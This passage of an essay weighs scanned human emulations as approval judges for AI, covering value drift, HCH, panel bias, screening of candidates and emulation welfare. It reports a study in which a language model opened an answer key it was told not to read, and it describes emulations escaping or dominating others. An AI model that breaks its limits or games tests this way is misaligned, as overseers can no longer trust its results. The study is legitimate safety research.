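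Hanson expects emulations to make this trade routinely. He forecasts that most work will be done by "spurs", copies that an emulation makes at the start of the working day and ends or retires by its close. Many of their tasks take about an hour. Spurs cost a third to a half as much as other workers, but they give up the chance to learn from their work. Hanson reached this forecast by considering wages rather than trust, so it gives some independent reason to think that much skilled work can be done in short pieces.

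Written notes can replace some of the lost learning, but they can also pass drift on to later copies. If one copy writes that it has thought hard about the brother's loan and that later copies should ignore their sympathy for him, a fresh copy may well obey because it trusts what an earlier copy of itself wrote. Notes are safer when they record evidence rather than conclusions.

### Building long thought from short sessions

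Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes Christiano's scheme for getting the results of long deliberation from a person who only ever thinks briefly. The scheme is recursive, as is its name, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from a machine that perfectly imitates that person's answers. The imitated person can also consult such a machine, and so on without end.

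The definition doesn't say how long each person thinks or mention resets, but it suits an emulated judge. The machine that imitates the overseer would be another fresh copy. If the first copy were asked whether to lend money to the overseer's brother, it might ask other copies whether the brother's business accounts look honest, what he did with earlier loans and how he would take a refusal. Each of those copies could pass smaller questions to further copies.

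If every copy asks six questions and the operators stop after three levels of questions, the number of sessions is

$$1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259$$

The copies would do 1,036 hours of thinking in total, slightly more than the continuous run. But each copy would run for only four hours from the saved state, so changes in the emulated brain would have almost no time to build up.

Christiano called HCH the best precisely specified model he had of a person's enlightened judgement, but also "a pretty problematic model". He didn't know whether a practical version would be as capable as the predictor it is built from, or whether its answers would still reflect the person's judgement. These aims conflict, because a judge who trusts answers without checking them will get more done but may act on a mistake from three levels down.

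The scheme depends on factored cognition, as does a frozen judge working from notes, so it might miss patterns that are spread across the evidence. For example, six copies that each read a sixth of the brother's letters might not notice that he becomes vague whenever he mentions his partner, while someone reading all of the letters might.

HCH gives less protection against being led astray by argument. A thousand hours of reasoning can lead to a strange conclusion whether one mind does it or 259 do, and the copy at the top would receive that conclusion with a good case for it. That copy does have an advantage over a judge that has spent six weeks reaching the same view, because it comes to the conclusion fresh, with the overseer's ordinary sense of what is absurd, and can reject it.

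### Who decides what counts as drift

Some people see little harm in value drift, because people usually endorse how their own values have changed. Few adults wish they still wanted what they wanted at five. If the emulated judge becomes wiser through long experience, resetting it loses that wisdom.

A sceptic in an online discussion of uploading guessed that about 70% of this endorsement is a tautology, since people assess their new values by those same values. The sceptic attributed another 20% to people justifying their past decisions, and only 10% to changes that the earlier person would have approved in advance. The numbers are invented, but the objection is a good one, because a judge that had gradually become callous would also approve of how it had changed.

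Hanson makes a similar point about whole societies in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. He says that big changes in values usually come at the end of a fight between factions, and he asks how far anyone can trust the winners' stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* adds that the people who came before value drift don't endorse it.

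With an emulation, operators could ask an earlier state of the same person whether it approves of a later change in judgment. Suppose the judge rated the brother's loan 0.7 at the start of a long run and 0.3 at the end. The operators could load the starting state and describe the change to it. If the later judge had discovered three unpaid debts, the starting state would probably lower its own rating as soon as it heard about them. In that case the judge had learned a fact and its values hadn't drifted. If the starting state agreed only after days of argument, the operators might have made it drift in the same way.

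We shouldn't always defer to the earlier self either. A five-year-old would object to their adult self buying insurance instead of toys. Someone who has never questioned a prejudice may reject the change they would later be most grateful for.

For short sessions, the approval-directed rule gives a fairly clear standard. The judge should give the rating that the overseer would have reached in the same few hours with the same information. Any other rating is an error, even if the judge endorses it. The standard fails for a thousand years of thought, because there is no fact about what the overseer would have concluded in a normal life of that length.

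In Christiano's proposal, an approval-directed machine can replace its overseer with a wiser one if the present overseer approves. He hopes the underlying values will stay the same when the overseer changes, but small differences could add up over a series of replacements. If each overseer accepts a successor whose ratings differ from its own by 0.02, twenty replacements could move a rating by 0.4, which the first overseer would never have accepted in one step. Comparing every successor with the original would prevent this, but it would also rule out any large improvement that the original couldn't recognise.

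The operators can't safely decide alone whether a change in the emulation's values counts as drift. If they can dismiss any rating they dislike as drift, they can keep resetting the emulation until it agrees with them, and its approval will then only reflect their own views. The overseer could limit this by writing down before the scan which changes to accept, and by naming someone other than the operators to apply those rules.

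## Whose brain would be scanned

Rules that an overseer writes before being scanned can keep the emulation close to that overseer, so the choice of overseer matters a great deal. The four main candidates are the user whose approval a machine is designed to earn, one person chosen for judgement and character, a panel of experts, and a representative sample of the public.

Suppose a landowner's machine proposes to fell an old wood beside a village and put up solar panels. Copies of different people might rate the plan like this:

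| Whose brain | What the rating predicts | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| The landowner | What the user would approve of | 0.9 |
| A retired magistrate known for fairness | What a person of good judgement would advise | 0.6 |
| Five ecologists and engineers | What experts would think of the consequences | 0.5 |
| A sample of the villagers | Whether the public would accept it | 0.3 |

Even if every copy here is perfectly accurate, the landowner's 0.9 predicts only the landowner's approval and is poor evidence that the plan is good for the village.

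### The case for each candidate

Copying the user fits the approval-directed rule best, because the right answer under that rule is the user's own rating, and nobody else has the same memories and reasons. But current scanning methods destroy the brain, which would kill the user. Until someone invents a harmless scan, a user's own copy could do little except help carry out the user's wishes after death.

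An emulation of one chosen person could serve many living users. If it cost $20 billion to create and a million households split the cost, each would pay $20,000. People already rely on trustees and magistrates they have never met, and a project could search widely for someone unusually wise and honest. But a wise stranger may disapprove of things the user has every right to do. Operators could ask the emulation what the user would think, but it would be guessing at someone else's opinion, and even married couples get that wrong.

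A panel of experts can catch mistakes that one person would miss, and no single member's quirks decide the result. The plan in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* is to copy AI safety researchers and run them faster, so it also relies on experts, but for research rather than ratings.

The best argument for scanning a sample of the public is that people affected by a decision deserve a say, whether or not they judge well. But a copy's approval only predicts consent, since the living person hasn't agreed to anything. At $4 billion a scan, copying 1,000 people would also cost $4 trillion, when researchers could survey them instead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that emulations would reveal much about human values that researchers couldn't learn more cheaply from living people and language models, an objection that is strongest for a public sample.

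### Whether a copied human is aligned with anyone else

Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* argues that emulations would not be aligned with humanity, because humans are not aligned with one another. Someone with human desires, as Stalin had, wants safety, comfort and admiration for themselves, and may not care whether other people have them. People invented locks because they could not rely on others to want what was good for them.

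Dearnaley grants that most people have a conscience, so they are generally not quite as badly misaligned as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. But he thinks a mind fit for unlimited power would have no selfish desires, and even good parents have some. Emulations could also run fast, copy themselves and perhaps upgrade themselves, so the most ruthless might come to dominate everyone, including the other emulations. He concludes that people would need well-aligned AI to keep emulations under control, so emulation can't be the way to make AI safe.

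Much of this concerns emulations that are free to improve themselves. An emulated judge that runs for four hours and can't change its own software gets all its power from the machine that acts on its ratings. That could still be a lot of power if the machine is capable, and an exact copy of a callous overseer will approve callous actions.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues instead that the only alignment worth pursuing is between one mind and one other. Its author doesn't believe in "human values" that everybody shares. The author argues that a person's values may be about as complicated as their whole mind, so the only way to find out exactly what those values imply is to run the mind. Values also tend to refer to the person who holds them. For example, the author wants to spend ten thousand years solving mathematics problems, and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved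 them.

The two views are largely compatible, since a copy can serve its original faithfully and still be bad for everyone else. A commenter on the post described a charming executive who seemed to place no value on other people, and said that a machine perfectly aligned with him or her would be a danger to humanity. The author replied that there should be many emulations, more than ten at first and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. This works only while no emulation is much stronger than the rest combined, and Dearnaley expects that condition to fail. A judge copied from one person therefore suits decisions that mostly affect that person, but it would be reckless to ask only the landowner about the landowner's wood.

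### What a panel can and can't correct

Suppose there is a right answer to how good a proposal is, and each judge's considered rating misses it by an error with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. This is a mistake in the judge's opinion, so it remains even after operators average out the variation between runs of that judge. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the typical error in the average of n judges is

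$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho}$$

The same formula described a neuron that adds up faulty inputs.

| Judges | Typical error if independent | Typical error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.11 |

With a correlation of 0.3, 25 judges cut the error from 0.20 to about 0.11. Adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.2 × √0.3, which is also about 0.11 and roughly the error that three independent judges would give.

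The remaining error is shared bias, the part of the error that all the judges have in common on a given question. If the ecologists and engineers all learned from the same outdated textbook that old woods store little carbon, they will all rate felling the wood too highly, and averaging their ratings can't correct that. Judges could also share a bias because they read the same misleading description of the plan, or because the same modelling fault affected every emulation, which would not happen with a panel of living people.

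Choosing dissimilar judges can therefore help more than choosing many. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 have a typical error of 0.106, slightly lower than that of an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.3. At $4 billion each, five scans would cost $20 billion and 25 would cost $100 billion. The correlation is hard to measure, however. Researchers can estimate it for forecasts by waiting to see what happens, but they will never have a list of correct answers to check moral judgments against.

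Panel members drawn from one country may share moral biases that none of them notice. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad and colleagues gave people three versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but the share who accepted each one varied substantially between countries. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett and colleagues, 2016) compared ten societies and found that people in all of them gave some weight to whether a person meant to do harm, but how much weight varied widely. Panels from two of these societies might therefore reach different verdicts on a woman who stirred sugar into her friend's coffee thinking it was poison, even if the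 members of each panel agreed closely with one another.

Both studies used invented stories, so they may not show how much real decisions would differ, but they make it doubtful that every disagreement is an error. If half a panel rates a plan 0.9 and half rates it 0.1 because they care about different things, the average of 0.5 matches nobody's rating. The operators should report the split as well as the average, and somebody then has to decide how to settle the disagreement.

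### Who would accept the scan

A project can choose only among people who are willing. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, asked 1,007 English-speaking adults to read a story about a scientist who has tiny robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his mind to a computer, leaving his body limp. Approval of his decision correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people coldly for one's own ends, and at 0.26 with willingness to accept killing or injuring one person to save several.

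Correlations this small are a poor guide to any individual, but they matter more when a group is chosen from one end of a population. If the volunteers came from the 1% of people who approve most, and both relationships were linear, they would on average be about half a standard deviation above the population in Machiavellianism and about 0.7 standard deviations above it in willingness to sacrifice one person for several, and a panel of them would share that bias.

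The effect may be smaller for several reasons. Approving of a scientist in a story is different from volunteering to die. The participants came from a website for paid research and did not represent the public. Laakasuo and colleagues had also predicted that psychopathy would be the trait that mattered, and examined Machiavellianism in an exploratory analysis after finding only a weak link with psychopathy.

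Religious belief would also skew who is scanned. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that people who believe in a soul or an afterlife, and who feel strongly that their lives matter, are the least likely to approve of uploading. A sample that matched the public in age and income could still leave out most of these people.

Some sceptics think only fanatics would volunteer for a fatal scan. Others point out that sane people have gone on military missions with terrible odds because they cared about something more than their own survival. Scanning donors only after they die naturally would avoid this problem, and many people might see it as similar to donating an organ. But most donors would then be old or ill, and illness might have changed their judgement. Someone who died suddenly might leave too few recorded verdicts to test the emulation against.

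### Assessing character beforehand

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) consider it crucial to screen for malevolence among the first people to be uploaded. They mean strong tendencies to manipulate others, crave admiration, feel no guilt or enjoy causing pain. Psychologists usually measure these traits with interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can pass by lying. The most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid prison and no reason to see a therapist, so they may have no criminal record or diagnosis.

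Althaus and Baumann suggest talking to people who have known the candidate and running background checks like those for a top-secret clearance, which can include interviews with former spouses and neighbours. A malevolent candidate could have charmed or bribed some of these people. Candidates would find it harder to fake a normal result on brain imaging that tests for distress at others' pain, but such a test probably requires much better neuroscience.

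How much protection screening gives depends on how many candidates are malevolent and how well they hide it. If 1% of candidates are malevolent, and the checks catch 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of everyone else, about one in 940 of the people who pass will be malevolent. If 5% of volunteers are malevolent and they hide it well enough that the checks catch only half, the figure is about one in 37.

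A 1 in 37 chance is alarming when one person will judge everything. A panel of 25 would have a roughly even chance of including at least one such person, but a single member could move the average by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A panel therefore protects better against one bad member than against a bias that all its members share.

Testers can also continue after the scan by giving copies staged chances to cheat, as Shulman proposed, though that means deceiving the copies.

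People chosen for their competence may not be acceptable to the public. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests selecting the first emulations for philosophical competence, so that they wouldn't make a mistaken view permanent. A commenter replied that this group would have a much higher share of atheists than the public, and that many people would oppose it for that reason.

### The power of the judge and of whoever holds the file

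A person whose copy became a standard judge would have influence that no living official has, because their opinions could settle questions in thousands of places at once, long after their death. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that emulation could preserve entire human minds, which later generations could consult about their own choices. That might help an institution stay true to its founders, but it could also tie people to the judgement of someone who died centuries earlier.

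Dearnaley suggests limiting this with a rule that an emulation would inherit its original's single vote and all copies would have to share it. By the same reasoning, 128 sessions with one judge measure one person's opinion precisely, and operators shouldn't present them as 128 opinions.

Whoever holds the saved file might gain more than the person it copies. They could secretly test hundreds of arguments on copies until one worked, then have a machine present it to the official judge, which starts from the same state as the copies. They could also force copies to work, or torture them for amusement. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* feared private servers full of emulations for this reason. The commenter thought democracies stay stable partly because citizens could revolt, so a government would have little reason to keep defending emulations that could never revolt.

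Several institutions could hold separate parts of the decryption key, so that nobody could open the file alone, and an independent auditor could keep a record of every session. These measures would stop a single thief or dishonest operator, but they would not prevent the misuse of a copy made before encryption, or stop the institutions from agreeing to misuse the file together.

### Whether the judge would have interests of its own

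Secret copies matter more if they can suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that a human-like emulation would be conscious and have interests that matter morally. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% probability that its interests would matter at least as much as an ordinary person's. An emulation would have many of the proposed signs of consciousness because it would closely resemble a conscious brain. They find the theories on which only living tissue can be conscious poorly supported, but accept that science may never conclusively refute them.

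Even a 1% chance that deleting a copy ends a person matters when there are many copies. Comparing two actions with 128 sessions each means deleting 256 copies, which gives an expected loss of about 2.6 people for one decision.

Bradley and Saad build their case around Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company assembles from thousands of people's scans and trains over millions of subjective years. They describe ten ways the company probably wrongs her: it creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They think a project would have to answer every charge, though they don't claim that a typical emulation would live this way or that nobody could treat one ethically.

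An emulated judge could avoid a few of these. Its operators would have no reason to brainwash it, because an emulation with rewritten values would no longer predict the overseer's approval. A good scan would also spare it Emma's long, confused half-consciousness, although failed early copies might go through something similar. But using a judge still involves confining, surveilling and deleting it, and deceiving it with the staged temptations.

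The company might argue that Emma's life is good on balance and that she wouldn't otherwise exist. Bradley and Saad reply that benefits don't usually cancel a wrong. For example, supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her later. And a pleasant life for one copy can't make up for the suffering of another.

The company might also say that the alternative is worse, because a less scrupulous rival would build emulations first or an unsafe one might overpower humanity. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often used this excuse for atrocities, and that if every company reasons this way, they will create the race they fear. This second defence has some force if a judge is checking an irreversible decision that affects millions of people, but almost none if the judge is making a routine choice, such as one between a plumber and a dentist.

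### Consent before copying

Emma can't properly consent to her training, because the company shapes the values she would use to decide. Copying a judge from a willing adult avoids this problem. Before the scan, the overseer can read the plans, ask questions, talk to relatives and refuse. The copy will remember agreeing and will have had the same reasons.

The original person's advance consent helps a good deal but may not be enough. If a copy is a separate person, the original is agreeing to something that will happen to someone else. A person may also sincerely accept deletion before being scanned, but the emulation may feel differently with twenty minutes left. Bradley and Saad stress that consent has to be informed and has to last, and no living person knows what being an emulation is like.

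Operators could ask each copy at the start of its session whether it is still willing. If one refused, most other copies from the same saved state would probably refuse too. Operators could also let a copy withdraw later and store it instead of deleting it. At the earlier price of $70,000 a month, storing all 256 copies from one comparison would cost about $18 million a month, unless engineers could save only what had changed. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, since someone would have to keep them forever or eventually destroy them.

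The staged tests are easier to justify because the overseer could agree beforehand to be deceived without knowing how, much as volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo.

Bradley and Saad suggest several policies, including research on AI consciousness, legal protections, and a tax on treating systems in ways that would be wrong if they have moral status. They also consider a global halt on more advanced systems until there is a plan for both safety and ethical treatment. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that due process and balancing competing rights can reconcile AI rights with safety. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists reasons to expect safety and ethical treatment to support each other. One is that an AI that already shares people's values needs less coercion.

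### Whether mistreatment would distort the ratings

An emulation might also need to be treated well to rate accurately. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* imagines a person who makes their own emulation work constantly for no reward, until it tries to escape and take over that person's life. A less resentful emulation might stop thinking hard about its ratings, or approve whatever would embarrass its operators.

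*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence of something similar in a language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. In 72 scenarios, the model received up to seven rejections of its work, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. It misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Nearly all of the increase came from the model opening an answer key it had been told not to read.

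The effect was narrow, since rejection didn't make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors. The experiments also covered only that model. Jhaveri and colleagues don't claim that Gemma feels anything, and use "functional welfare" to mean behaviour that resembles the effects of doing well or badly. An emulated person might react more strongly than Gemma, or might be too conscientious to react at all.

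The same experiments give a reason not to solve the problem by editing the judge's mood. Training the model to have a joyful personality made it less frustrated and less likely to break rules, but it also noticed fewer planted errors, about 25% instead of about 40%. A judge made permanently cheerful could similarly miss flaws in a proposal, and it would no longer be an accurate copy of the overseer.

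Resetting the emulation prevents grievances from building up across sessions, but it also weakens the practical argument for kindness. If operators mistreat a copy and then delete it, the next copy remembers nothing and its ratings don't suffer. The ethical case for treating copies well therefore can't rest on the reliability of their ratings alone.

Reliability does depend on anything the judge knows at the start of every session, such as the fact that it will be deleted at the end. Operators could measure the effect of this knowledge by truthfully telling 128 copies that they will be stored and another 128 that they will be deleted, then asking both groups the same question. With the variation between sessions assumed earlier, this test would usually detect a difference of 0.05 in the average rating. At two minutes a session, it would cost about $340,000, plus storage.
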